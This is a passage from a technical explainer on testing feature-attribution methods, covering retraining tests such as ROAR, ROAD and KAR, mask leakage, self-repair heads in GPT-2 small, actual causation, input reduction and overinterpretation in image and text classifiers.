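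Masks alone can leak a lot of information about an image's class. Rong and colleagues trained a network on the masks for images in CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, without the pixel values. With masks from a smoothed version of integrated gradients, it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images.

Their alternative, ROAD ("remove and debias"), makes the removed pixels harder to spot by replacing each one with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, plus a little noise. The four direct neighbours have a weight of 1/6 each and the four diagonal ones 1/12. When neighbouring pixels are also missing, the method solves for all the missing values together.

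They then compared the rankings of eight attribution methods when removing the most important pixels first and when removing the least important first. With a fixed replacement colour, the two rankings had a rank correlation of −0.01 after retraining, which means no agreement. With the new replacement, the correlation rose to 0.61. Skipping retraining also changed the results little, with a rank correlation between results with and without it of 0.84 when the most important pixels were removed first and 0.94 when the least important were. ROAD therefore leaves out retraining. Evaluating one method took 33 seconds, compared with 3,903 for ROAR.

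Agreement between the two orders of removal is reassuring but doesn't prove that either is right. A set of features can be necessary without being sufficient, so two sound tests may disagree. Rong and colleagues note that perfect agreement might not be desirable. Filling in a removed pixel with the average of its neighbours can also restore what the tester removed. Adjacent pixels in CIFAR-10 have a correlation of 0.89, so the average almost reproduces an isolated missing pixel.

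### Blurry rankings

Smoothing an attribution map can by itself improve its ROAR score. Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, demonstrated this on photographs of birds with two random rankings that contained no information about the network. One removed scattered pixels, and the other removed a single rectangle of the same total area. With half of each image removed, accuracy after retraining was 71.0% for scattered pixels and 28.2% for the rectangle. With 90% removed, it was 62.0% and 5.3%.

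They also applied two simple filters to the maps from real attribution methods. One blurred the map, and the other replaced each value with the highest value nearby. They tested each filter in 81 comparisons, across three datasets, nine types of map and three removal levels. On ROAR, blurring improved the score in 76 comparisons and the other filter in 74. On ROAD, the counts were 78 and 76, so hiding the mask did not remove the effect. Across the unfiltered maps, smoothness alone accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy, depending on the dataset and the share of pixels removed.

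The filters saw only the map, so they could not have added information about the network. Song and colleagues express this with the data processing inequality. If Z stands for the network and the attribution method, X for the image, A for the map and Ã for the filtered map, then

I(Z; Ã | X) ≤ I(Z; A | X)

They also give an example with two features, x₁ and x₂, which are independent coin flips. The correct label is x₁, and the attribution method ranks either feature first at random. Removing the top feature leaves x₁ in place half the time, so a retrained model can reach 75% accuracy. If a filter changes every ranking so that x₁ comes first, accuracy falls to 50%, the best possible ROAR score, even though the ranking no longer depends on what the model does.

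The inequality still allows some improvements from blurring to be real. Averaging neighbouring values may turn a noisy map into a better ranking, just as averaging several thermometer readings gives a better estimate without a new measurement. But noise reduction can't explain why a random rectangle does so much better than random pixels. A fair control for a smooth map would be an equally smooth random map. Hooker and colleagues noticed that squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad tended to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels spread across the image, so some of the large gap on ROAR may come from the shapes of the maps.

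### Features that count against the prediction

*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2025) found another reason for the poor results on ROAR. When the test removes features in order of their signed scores, it removes those with negative scores last, and these can become strong evidence for the class they originally counted against.

An invented set of 1,000 handwritten digits, 100 of each kind, shows how this happens. A long straight stroke appears in all the ones and in 80 of the sevens, but in no other digit. A network treats the stroke as evidence for a one, so the stroke has a positive score in images of ones and a negative score in images of sevens. The test therefore removes it from all the ones and leaves it in the sevens. The 80 images that still contain the stroke are all sevens, so a retrained network can learn that the stroke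 indicates a seven, the reverse of what the original network had learned.

In general, let γ be the share of images in the class, p the share that contain the feature, and α the probability of the class when the feature is present. Removing the feature from the other class changes the probabilities as follows:

| | Before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the class, feature present | α | 1 |
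| Probability of the class, feature absent | (γ − αp)/(1 − p) | (γ − αp)/(1 − αp) |

For the sevens, γ is 0.10, p is 0.18 and α is 0.44. The probability of a seven rises from 0.44 to 1 when the stroke is present, and falls from 0.024 to 0.022 when it is absent. Both changes make the stroke more informative, raising its mutual information with the class "seven" from 0.15 to 0.33 bits. Cai and colleagues prove the general result using an approximation and assuming that the feature is more common than the class. The feature must also appear in the class it counts against, because otherwise the network would have nothing left to learn from.

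Even a correct attribution method can give negative scores to parts of the object itself. Because a classifier's probabilities add up to 1, a feature that raises the raw score of the right class can still lower that class's probability by raising the scores of other classes more. Suppose three classes have equal scores, and a feature adds 1 to the score of class A and 2 to the score of class B. The probability of A falls from 0.33 to 0.24. Cai and colleagues show a photograph labelled "kite" in which some of the object's pixels had negative scores and remained visible after ROAR had removed 90% of the image.

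This helps explain the ImageNet table. For a method with positive and negative scores, removing the top 90% leaves the most negative pixels, while KAR keeps the most positive. Integrated gradients led to 68.20% accuracy with removal and 70.38% with KAR, which suggests that both ends of the ranking hold useful evidence.

Ranking features by the size of their scores, regardless of sign, would avoid this problem. Hooker and colleagues had tried this by squaring the scores of the three popular methods, which moved them from worse than random to slightly better than random. The sign problem can therefore explain why these methods did worse than random, but not most of the much larger advantage of squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad. Smoothness may partly explain that advantage.

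### Keeping features and fine-tuning

Cai and colleagues prefer to keep the top features rather than remove them. To do well on ROAR, an attribution method must find everything in the data that could help with the task, including evidence that the original model never learned to use, whereas a keep test only requires the selected features to be useful. Cai and colleagues argue that Hooker and colleagues underrated KAR, because the wide spread of ROAR scores came from mixing methods that have negative scores with methods that do not.

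They also propose two versions that need less computation. KAFT ("keep and fine-tune") starts from the original network instead of random weights and continues training it on altered images. KAFT-C updates only the final layer, which turns the network's internal representation into class scores. Because the other layers don't change, the result is more closely tied to the model the ranking describes. Using 10% of the training images for 10% of the usual number of passes reduces the training computation by a factor of 100.

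The table shows accuracies on CIFAR-10 with 90% of the pixels replaced.

| Test | Better result | Random | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROAR | Lower | 63.3% | 74.1% | 84.2% | 79.5% |
| KAR | Higher | 63.3% | 72.6% | 83.5% | 83.9% |
| KAFT | Higher | 42.2% | 46.4% | 62.5% | 70.0% |
| KAFT-C | Higher | 19.1% | 19.8% | 23.9% | 31.6% |

Integrated gradients ranks first in all three keep tests, although its lead over SmoothGrad on KAR is smaller than the variation between runs. The methods ranked in the same order on two other small datasets. KAFT-C accuracies are low because most of the network has never adapted to the altered images, but the test is meant to show how the methods rank.

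Cai and colleagues treat this order as support for their tests, since they expected integrated gradients to perform best on theoretical grounds. This evidence is weaker than it seems because the tests filled the removed pixels with the same baseline that integrated gradients uses, which can favour the method regardless of its merits. The leak that Rong and colleagues found can also still affect keep tests, since the shape of the kept region can reveal the class. In KAR this would raise accuracy and make a ranking look better than it is. Freezing most of the network should limit the leak in KAFT-C, but may not stop it.

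On Swin, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, integrated gradients unexpectedly did no better than random. One possible reason is that interactions cancel along the straight path from the baseline to the input. For f(x₁, x₂) = (x₁ − x₂)² at the input (1, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0), the two features are equal at every point on the path, so both get a score of zero, although changing either one alone would change the output. Adding noise to the points along the path largely fixed the problem on Swin.

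### Limiting what the test removes

ROAR and KAFT train the network on images altered according to the ranking being tested, so the network may learn to recognise the masks. *F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by fine-tuning a copy of the model on inputs with random features missing. The same copy is then used for every attribution method.

They also limit how much the test removes, so that its inputs resemble those used in fine-tuning. For an input with n features and a top set of s features, the number removed is

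min(αs, βn)

where α is the share of the top set that the tester would like to remove and β is the largest share of the input that was missing during fine-tuning. In an image of 1,000 pixels with a top set of 400, α = 0.5 would remove 200 pixels, but β = 0.1 reduces this to 100. The method picks those 100 at random from the top set and averages the result over many draws.

Zheng and colleagues checked their test by adding increasing amounts of noise to an established ranking. A sound test should give worse scores to noisier rankings. The table shows the rank correlations for removal tests on two image datasets. A value of −1 means the test put the rankings in exactly the right order, and +1 means exactly the reverse order.

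| Dataset and starting ranking | No retraining | ROAR | Random partial removal | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, squared SmoothGrad | −0.68 | −0.66 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| Tiny ImageNet, squared SmoothGrad | −0.69 | −0.83 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Tiny ImageNet, Grad-CAM | −0.97 | 0.63 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

Random partial removal, an earlier method that removes some of the top set without fine-tuning the model, gave the right order in three of the four cases. Fine-tuning improved the result in the fourth, though even F-Fidelity did not get that order fully right.

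On CIFAR-100, ROAR almost always ranked noisier versions of the Grad-CAM map as better. Leakage may be the reason, since noise breaks up a compact mask whose shape reveals the class. Smoothness can't explain the result, because noise makes a smooth map rougher and should have worsened its score.

Tests that kept the top features ordered the noisy rankings correctly on both image datasets, even without retraining, which supports Cai and colleagues' preference for keeping them. But the pattern reversed on sensor readings used to detect boiler faults, where the removal tests were nearly perfect. The keep tests had correlations of 0.22 without retraining, 0.36 with retraining and 0.86 for F-Fidelity, where +1 means the correct order.

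Hase and colleagues object to any test that uses a separate model for evaluation, because the scores may not apply to the original model. The objection applies to F-Fidelity, although fine-tuning should change a model less than retraining it from scratch.

### Matching the remedy to the question

These methods test different things, so a ranking can pass one and fail another without contradiction.

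| Question | Suitable test | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| How does this exact model respond to the altered input? | Removal or isolation test with no further training | The response may depend on the random seed |
| What has the model learned to treat as evidence? | The same tests on a model trained with random removals | The developer must plan for it during training |
| Which attribution method ranks the features of an existing model best? | F-Fidelity or KAFT-C | Both change the model, and masks may still leak the class in KAFT-C |
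| Can a model still do the task without these features? | ROAR, with features ranked by the size of their scores | A new model may use substitutes, or learn from the shape of the mask |
| Are these features enough to do the task? | KAR | The shape of the kept region may reveal the class |

ROAD replaces removed pixels with an average of their neighbours, and a tester can use the same rule in other tests on images. Smoothness can affect any comparison between maps that remove differently shaped regions, and adding a control map of similar smoothness takes little extra work.

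A lender that must explain a refusal to an applicant needs to understand the model that made the decision. If the lender removed missed payments from its data and retrained, it would learn whether its other records could predict default, but the retrained model might have little in common with the one that refused the applicant.

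## When the prediction survives the loss of its top features

Replacing every highly ranked feature in a removal test sometimes barely changes the output. This shows that the low-ranked features are sufficient for the prediction, but not that the model ignored the top ones.

Suppose the bank uses an either-or model that adds 0.50 to the estimate when an applicant has missed three or more payments or has a flag of 1. An attribution method ranks missed payments first for the refused applicant from the earlier sections. The table compares the either-or model with the flag model, which ignores the number of missed payments.

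| Altered application | Flag model | Either-or model |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Missed payments removed | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Flag removed | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Both removed | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Only missed payments kept | 0.10 | 0.60 |

Removing the missed payments leaves both models' estimates at 0.80. The ranking is wrong for the flag model, but in the either-or model the missed payments and the flag are redundant, since either one is enough for a refusal. Keeping only the missed payments distinguishes the two models, because the bank would still refuse the applicant under the either-or model but would approve the application under the flag model.

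### Four causes and their checks

| Possible cause | Check | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The ranking is wrong | Keep only the top features, then remove others instead | The top features don't preserve the output, and removing others changes it |
| The evidence is redundant | Keep each group of features alone, then remove the groups together | Each group preserves the output, and removing them together changes it |
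| A backup acts only after the loss | Measure what the model's other internal parts contribute before and after the removal, then hold them at their earlier values | Their contributions grow, and the output changes when they are held |
| The model gives a default answer | Replace every feature | The output stays the same |

The check for a default answer should come first, because it takes only one run of the model and can make the other checks unnecessary. All the loan models approve a typical applicant. If a tester starts from an approved applicant and replaces features with typical values, the estimate can only fall, so the approval holds whichever features the tester removes. Chockler, Kroening and Sun (2021), in *Compositional Explanations for Image Classifiers*, define an explanation as a smallest set of pixels that preserves the label when a background colour covers the rest. They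 say this set can't be empty, which is true only if the classifier gives a plain background a different label. Otherwise the empty set is sufficient, and the tester needs another replacement rule or a finer measure than the label.

When words are removed from a text, a language model can often use the remaining words to make up for them. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on uncorrupted number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8. One network still predicted the next number correctly 50% of the time when 40% of the sequence was corrupted. Switching off attention heads in one layer, up to all eight, changed accuracy little on average, so the recovery did not depend on a dedicated backup in any one layer.

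They also damaged questions given to five existing language models. These models may have answered partly from knowledge acquired in training, and such an answer can look like a default when a tester tries only one question. Blanking the text of many questions with different answers would help to tell the two apart, because a default stays the same across questions, while stored knowledge produces different answers that are often right.

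### Interactions between features

The formula for the average removal curve used interactions, the part of a joint effect that the effects of smaller removals don't account for. Here we count a fall in the output as positive, which reverses the signs in that formula. The interaction between the two inputs is then 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 in the OR model and 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 in the AND model.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, use the general version of this calculation. Let d(A) be the drop from removing the set A, with d(∅) = 0. The interaction of a set T is

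I(T) = Σ_{A ⊆ T} (−1)^(|T| − |A|) d(A)

and the drop from removing any set M is the sum of the interactions of all its non-empty subsets:

d(M) = Σ_{∅ ≠ T ⊆ M} I(T)

Testing features in pairs isn't always enough. If a model outputs 1 when at least one of three inputs is 1, removing any one or two of them from (1, 1, 1) changes nothing. The output drops only when all three are removed, so every pairwise interaction is 0 and the whole drop comes from the three-way interaction.

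The number of sets grows too fast to test them all. GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, has 144 attention heads, parts that carry information between word positions. They form 10,296 pairs, 487,344 triples and about 2 × 10⁴³ sets in total. Mueller (2024) notes in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that even fast approximations can't cover every combination, and suggests a greedy search, which builds up a set one part at a time.

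### Causes that a single removal misses

Courts often apply the but-for test, asking whether an outcome would have happened without a particular act. In *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, Halpern (2015) describes a forest that burns down after an arsonist drops a match and lightning strikes. Either alone would have burned the forest down, so under the but-for test neither caused the fire.

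Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition of actual causation that also considers contingencies, which are settings of the other variables. Roughly, an event is a cause if the outcome depends on it under some permitted contingency. *Explaining Image Classifiers* (2024) points out that the but-for test is the special case in which nothing else is held fixed.

The 2001 and 2005 versions of the definition let a contingency change other variables. If the arsonist drops no match, the fire depends on the lightning, so the lightning is a cause. By the same argument, the match is also a cause. Halpern's 2015 version only lets a contingency hold variables at their actual values. The match was actually dropped, so the fire still happens without the lightning, and the lightning is not a cause by itself. The lightning and the match together are the cause, and each is part of it.

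In another example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Billy's throw is a backup, since his rock would have shattered the bottle if she hadn't thrown. A model that records only the two throws and the bottle is the OR model again, and it treats both throws alike. Halpern adds variables for whether each rock hits the intact bottle. Billy's rock did not hit it, so the test holds that variable at "no" and removes Suzy's throw. The bottle now survives, which makes her throw a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, whichever variables the test holds at their actual values.

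The same ambiguity affects tests that use only a model's inputs and outputs. A loan program that always reads both the missed payments and the flag can give the same outputs as one that reads the flag only when the applicant has missed fewer than three payments. The tester has to look at the steps between input and output to tell redundant evidence from a backup.

### Turning the definition into a test

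Chockler and colleagues simplify the 2005 definition for images by assuming that different areas are independent. A pixel p is a cause of the label if there is a set W of other pixels, called a witness, that meets two conditions:

- Replacing any part of W, or all of it, leaves the label unchanged.
- Replacing W and p together changes the label.

The first condition prevents the tester from crediting p with a change that the other pixels produced. If the smallest witness has k pixels, the responsibility of p is 1/(k + 1). A pixel that changes the label by itself has a responsibility of 1, and a pixel that is not a cause has a responsibility of 0.

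The calculation also works for other kinds of features. In the either-or model, removing the flag alone doesn't change the refusal, but removing the missed payments as well reverses it. Each of these two features is therefore a witness for the other, and each has a responsibility of 1/2. Income has a responsibility of 0 because no witness makes the refusal depend on it. *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations* (2026) describes a classifier in which changing one feature alters the label only after two others have changed. If no smaller witness exists, that feature's responsibility is 1/3.

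Checking every possible witness in an image would take too long, so Chockler and colleagues divide the image into four areas, which can be masked in only 16 ways. They calculate each area's responsibility, then subdivide the areas that have some responsibility and repeat the process. An object in the centre could give all four areas the same responsibility, so they average the results over several random divisions. The method can miss a responsible pixel if the area around it has no responsibility, although they did not encounter this in practice.

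Mueller suggests adding signals as well as removing them, because each test finds causes that the other misses. In the OR model, changing either input of (0, 0) to 1 changes the output, but removing one input from (1, 1) does not. The results are reversed in the AND model, where only the removal changes the output.

### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

The best-documented backups are in GPT-2 small. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Researchers had identified three attention heads that help write the correct name to the output. Gong and colleagues ablated these heads by setting their outputs to zero. The margin between the scores for the correct name and the other name fell only from 2.57 to 2.29.

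The next table shows how much each group of heads contributed directly to the margin. The contributions do not add up to the margin because other parts of the model also affect it.

| Heads | Before removal | After removing the three main heads |
|---|---|---|
| Three main heads | 2.52 | 0 |
| Eight known backups | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |

The total contribution of the eight backups nearly tripled, but this increase of 1.1 was only about half of the compensation. The total for the other 133 heads rose by about 1.2. *Copy Suppression* (2023) helps explain the increase in these other heads. It attributes 39% of the self-repair in this task to two heads that normally lower the score of the name. When the main heads are missing, these two pay less attention to the name and lower its score less.

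Removing the main heads and the backups together reveals the interaction:

| Heads removed | Sum of the single drops | Joint drop |
|---|---|---|
| Three main heads | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

If each group counts as one feature, the interaction is 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = 0.72. With both groups removed, about half the margin remains, and the model still scores the correct name higher in 71% of cases.

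*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found self-repair in models of several families and sizes, especially in later layers. The repair was imperfect, so removing a head usually still had a small effect. Mueller's claim that single removals reveal the main part and miss only its backup depends on this imperfection, because a single removal would miss both if the repair were perfect.

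### Conditional co-ablation

Gong and colleagues developed conditional co-ablation to find backups once the main parts are known. It removes each candidate part twice, once from the intact model and once after removing the main set S, and calculates how much the candidate's effect grows:

score(u) = E(effect of removing u when S is absent) − E(effect of removing u when S is present)

E measures the size of an effect across the model's whole vocabulary. If vᵢ is the change in the score of word i, pᵢ is that word's probability in the intact model, and v̄ is the average change weighted by those probabilities, then

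E(v) = Σᵢ pᵢ(vᵢ − v̄)²

averaged over the prompts. Adding the same amount to every word's score gives E = 0, since it does not change the probabilities.

The score is easier to interpret in a simpler version that uses the squared drop in the output. Let S contain x₁ and let the candidate be x₂. In the OR model, removing x₂ has no effect when x₁ is present and an effect of 1 when it is absent, so the score is 1. In the AND model, the effects are reversed, so the score is −1. A feature whose removal has the same effect with or without S scores 0, however important the feature is.

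Gong and colleagues prove that the change in the candidate's effect, before E converts it to a size, equals the sum of all interactions between the candidate and members of S. With three main heads, that sum has seven terms for each candidate. The method obtains the sum without calculating each term, and it scores all 141 candidates with 284 evaluations of the model on the prompts.

They also prove that some measurements of the intact model can't identify a backup. Suppose the output depends on q + (1 − q)a, where q is the signal from the main part and a is the signal from the backup. When q and a can only be 0 or 1, this is the OR model. When q is 1, the expression equals 1 whatever a is, so removing the backup has no effect and the gradient with respect to a is zero. An irrelevant part can have the same activity, gradient and removal effect. Any score based only on those three measurements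 must rate the two parts equally, even though only the backup affects the output when q falls to 0.

The proof does not rule out finding backup heads with other measurements of an intact model, and some of these measurements did find them in GPT-2 small. The table shows the probability that each method ranks a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen head that is not a backup, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

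| Measure | Requires removing the main heads? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of removing each head alone | No | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based score from the intact model | No | 0.665 |
| Similarity of activity to the main heads | No | 0.93 |
| Attention to the correct name | No | 0.96 |
| Effect of removing each head after the main heads | Yes | 0.758 |
| Conditional co-ablation | Yes | 0.941 |

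The attention measure works only because the researchers already knew what kind of head to look for. Comparing heads by how similar their activity is requires knowing only the main heads, but it doesn't show whether a similar head compensates for their loss. Conditional co-ablation ranked many backup heads highly, but only four of the eight known backups were in its top eight.

The result depended on which heads were removed. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the main heads in layer depth and in the effects of removal. When they used these sets instead of the main heads, the result fell to about 0.40.

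They then used a freezing test, which applies Halpern's treatment of Suzy and Billy to a network. They removed the main heads while holding the eight known backups at their original outputs, so the backups couldn't respond. The margin fell by a further 0.57, for a total loss of 0.85 instead of 0.28. With the method's own top eight heads frozen, the loss was 0.90, compared with an average of 0.27 for random sets. This is good evidence that the selected heads do some of the repair, although a large loss doesn't prove that a set contains only backups.

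The evidence from other settings is weaker. The score correlated positively with the repair measured by freezing in 11 of 12 further tests, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, removing the selected heads along with the main ones did more damage than removing random heads. But removing heads chosen by a gradient-based score from the intact models did slightly more damage on average, 6.86 times that of random removal compared with 6.70. The tester must also supply the main set, so the method can't find a backup when that set is unknown.

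### Overlapping effects in a single-cell model

In the OR model, removing features together does more damage than you would expect from removing each one alone. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (Kendiukhov, 2026) reports the opposite pattern in Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in individual cells. The features are internal signals extracted by a sparse autoencoder, a network that separates a model's activity into many components. Kendiukhov took eight groups of three features, removed the features in each group singly and in every combination, and measured the effects on features in a later layer.

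The joint effect of removing features averaged 0.74 times the sum of their single effects for pairs and 0.59 times for groups of three from the same biological pathway. Once two features were missing, removing the third usually added little. Of 5,000 measured effects, 94.1% were smaller than the sum of the single effects and only 0.14% were larger.

Judging by the small models, the Geneformer results show that the features' effects overlap, but they give little sign of backups and do not rule out logical gates that need several features at once. Kendiukhov interprets the results as massive redundancy and as evidence that the model has no such gates. But an AND gate, which needs both inputs, also produces overlapping effects. Removing either input has an effect of 1, and so does removing both, so the joint effect is 0.5 times the sum of the single effects. OR redundancy gives a joint effect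 larger than the sum, as it did in GPT-2 small.

Shared biology may not explain the overlap either. The one group that combined features from different pathways had a ratio of 0.56, slightly lower than the average for features from the same pathway. One group is too few to settle the question.

The two patterns produce different removal curves. With OR-type redundancy, the output stays flat at first and falls when the last copy is removed. With effects like those in Geneformer, the early removals cause most of the change in output and later ones add little. A flat stretch late in the curve therefore doesn't show that the later features were unimportant in the intact model.

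### A search that found no backup

Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, looked for a backup mechanism and found none. They studied how four language models choose between a person and a thing. "The victim was examined by the" should be followed by a person, such as a doctor, while "The victim was blinded by the" favours a thing. They ranked the connections between the models' internal parts, then replaced the signals on the top connections with signals from the paired sentence. Their faithfulness score is 1 when the model keeps its original preference and 0 when its preference matches the paired sentence.

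Replacing the signals on just 20 connections lowered faithfulness to between 0.014 and 0.056. None of the other sets of 20 they tried lowered it below 0.583. They then excluded the top 20 connections and searched the rest of each model for a new circuit, meaning a set of connections that could restore the preference. The best circuits reached a faithfulness of only 0.016 to 0.056. When they excluded the whole original circuit, the maximum was 0.0004.

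The second search adds little to the first result. If a strong backup had responded to the loss of the 20 connections, the model's preference should have survived their removal. It may not have survived because those connections included the route from the input to the first layer's processing unit. If information about the verb enters there, later parts of the model may have had nothing to rebuild it from. Punzo and colleagues caution that their search could miss a backup that is spread across many connections, or one that appears only with different sentences or a different measure.

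## When a few features are enough, even ones that mean nothing to people

A tester can keep removing features as long as the model's output stays the same, rather than choosing in advance which ones to isolate. The features left at the end are often words or pixels from which nobody could work out the answer, although it seems reasonable to expect the ones a person would pick.

### Dropping the least important word

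Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, introduced a procedure called input reduction:

1. Record the label y that the model predicts for the full text x, and its probability f(y | x).
2. For each word, calculate how far that probability falls without it: f(y | x) − f(y | x without the word).
3. Delete the word with the lowest value.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 on the shortened text, and stop just before the prediction changes.

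To save computation, they estimated step 2 from gradients. They also followed up to five deletion paths at once to find shorter texts.

They tested three tasks. In SQuAD, a model answers a question about a paragraph. In VQA, it answers a question about an image. In SNLI, it decides whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. They shortened only the question or the hypothesis, to an average of 2.27 words for SQuAD, 2.30 for VQA and 1.50 for SNLI. The model correctly answered the SQuAD question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" with a confidence of 0.78. When only the word "did" remained, it gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91.

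In another example, the paragraph describes where two football teams trained, and the question is "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" The question stopped making sense as soon as the first word, "Broncos", was removed, because a reader could no longer tell which team it was about. The model's confidence stayed near 0.9 as more words were removed, even when the question was reduced to "Where did practice Super?"

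For each task, Feng and colleagues then gave people 200 examples that the models had answered correctly. The last column comes from a remedy described below.

| Task | People, original text | People, reduced text | People, reduced text after the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (word overlap with the right answer) | 80.6 | 31.7 | 51.6 |
| VQA | 76.1% | 40.6% | 51.9% |
| SNLI, implied | 76.4% | 27.7% | 32.4% |
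| SNLI, neither | 55.4% | 52.7% | 50.5% |
| SNLI, contradicted | 76.2% | 60.6% | 63.9% |

People did fairly well on reduced contradictions, but this may be because they avoided answering "implied" when unsure. Their accuracy on reduced "implied" examples was below the 33% expected from guessing.

### Sufficient input subsets

Input reduction can stop too early, because an output that drops after one deletion may recover after the next. Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, avoid this by removing everything first. Their method looks for sufficient input subsets, which are small sets of features that keep the output at or above a threshold τ when average values replace the rest:

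1. Mask the feature whose loss lowers the output least. Repeat until every feature is masked, and note the order.
2. Restore the features in reverse order, starting with the last one masked, until the output reaches τ. The restored features form one sufficient subset.
3. Set that subset aside and repeat both steps on the other features, until those that remain can't reach τ together.

For the OR model from earlier, the method finds two subsets of one input each. For the AND model, it finds one subset containing both inputs. If a fully masked input already reaches τ, the method returns nothing, because the model gives that output by default.

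Take an invented classifier that scores beer reviews for a good aroma and flags any review that scores at least 0.85. The score starts at 0.50, and "great" adds 0.40. "Not" and "bad" together add 0.05, but without the other, "not" subtracts 0.20 and "bad" subtracts 0.45. "Aroma" has no effect. Backward selection on the review "great aroma not bad" goes as follows:

| Words left | Score |
|---|---|
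| great, aroma, not, bad | 0.95 |
| great, not, bad | 0.95 |
| great, not | 0.70 |
| great | 0.90 |
| none | 0.50 |

Input reduction stops at three words because deleting any of them lowers the score below 0.85. Backward selection continues and finds that "great" is enough by itself. The other three words score only 0.55 together, so they don't form a second sufficient subset.

The method can still miss the smallest subset, since it follows only one path. Carter and colleagues prove the weaker property that masking any one feature in a subset it finds would take the output below τ. The number of model runs grows with the square of the input's length. For a review of 100 words, finding the first subset takes about 5,000 runs.

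### A twentieth of the pixels

In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) applied backward selection to CIFAR-10. They kept 5% of each image, or about 51 of its 1,024 pixels, and set the rest to zero. The table shows the accuracy of ResNet18, one of their networks.

| Training images | Test images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Full | 95.2% |
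| Full | Selected 5% | 94.8% |
| Full | Random 5% | 10.1% |
| Selected 5% | Selected 5% | 95.0% |
| Random 5% | Random 5% | 51.3% |

The network trained on full images had slightly higher average confidence on the selected pixels alone than on the full images. Four people who tried to classify 100 of these reduced images averaged 19.2% accuracy, where guessing would give 10%. People classify about 94% of the full images correctly.

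Carter and colleagues call it overinterpretation when a classifier finds strong evidence in parts of an image that mean nothing to people. They found it in ImageNet photographs too, where the Inception v3 network needed an average of 9% of the pixels to be at least 90% confident. In a photograph of a pizza, the selected pixels were mostly on the edge of the plate and the table, and in one of a traffic light, they were in the sky.

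### Overconfidence or real signal

One explanation is that networks are overconfident on strange inputs. Ordinary training never rewards uncertain predictions on meaningless questions, so a model's confidence may stay high on them. Feng and colleagues tested a remedy by continuing to train their models on ordinary examples while rewarding uncertain predictions on reduced ones. Accuracy on ordinary examples barely changed, but reduced SQuAD questions grew from 2.27 to 4.97 words on average, and people understood them better. The same training with randomly shortened texts did not lengthen the reduced examples.

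The other explanation is that the leftover features carry a real statistical signal that people don't notice. For example, a cancer classifier relied on rulers in skin photographs, because dermatologists tend to include a ruler when they already suspect cancer. To test for such signals, Carter and colleagues trained new networks on the selected pixels alone. If those pixels only triggered a quirk in the original network, a new network trained on them should do poorly on new images. It reached 95.0% accuracy, and they concluded that the signal was real.

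That conclusion is too strong, because the original network used the full images to choose which pixels to keep, in the test set as well as the training set. The positions of the kept pixels can therefore reveal its prediction. Rong and colleagues found the same leak in retraining tests. Networks with other designs also learned from the selected pixels, but they could have used the leak too. Training a network on the positions without the colours would show how much the colours add.

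The random pixels give cleaner evidence because their positions don't depend on the class. A network trained on them reached 51.3% accuracy, so even 51 scattered pixels contain a good deal of information about the class. But the original network did no better than guessing on random pixels, so that information does not explain its confidence on the selected ones.

Another check is to test the same subset on a different model. One ResNet18 reached 94.8% accuracy on the pixels selected with it, but a second copy trained from another random start reached only 25.8% on those pixels. Carter and colleagues infer that networks can learn many different patterns from the same data. The gap could equally come from each network having its own quirks on masked images. Reduced texts carried over much better. When Feng and colleagues gave 150 reduced SNLI examples to a network with a different design,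 it made the same prediction as the original network 81.3% of the time, which suggests that both had learned something from the dataset.

### Answering from part of the input

A partial-input baseline is a model that receives only the same part of every example, such as the hypothesis without the premise. Because that part is the same each time, the choice of part can't reveal the answer. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on SNLI hypotheses alone. It labelled 67.0% of examples correctly, compared with 34.3% for always giving the most common label.

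The hypotheses contain clues because of how people wrote them. Paid workers read a premise and invented one sentence for each label. To contradict the premise, they often used the word "nobody" or said that someone was sleeping. To write a sentence that the premise implied, they often replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". Hypotheses written by language models contain similar clues. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), a classifier trained on SNLI hypotheses got 72% right on SNLI and 88% on hypotheses written by GPT-4.

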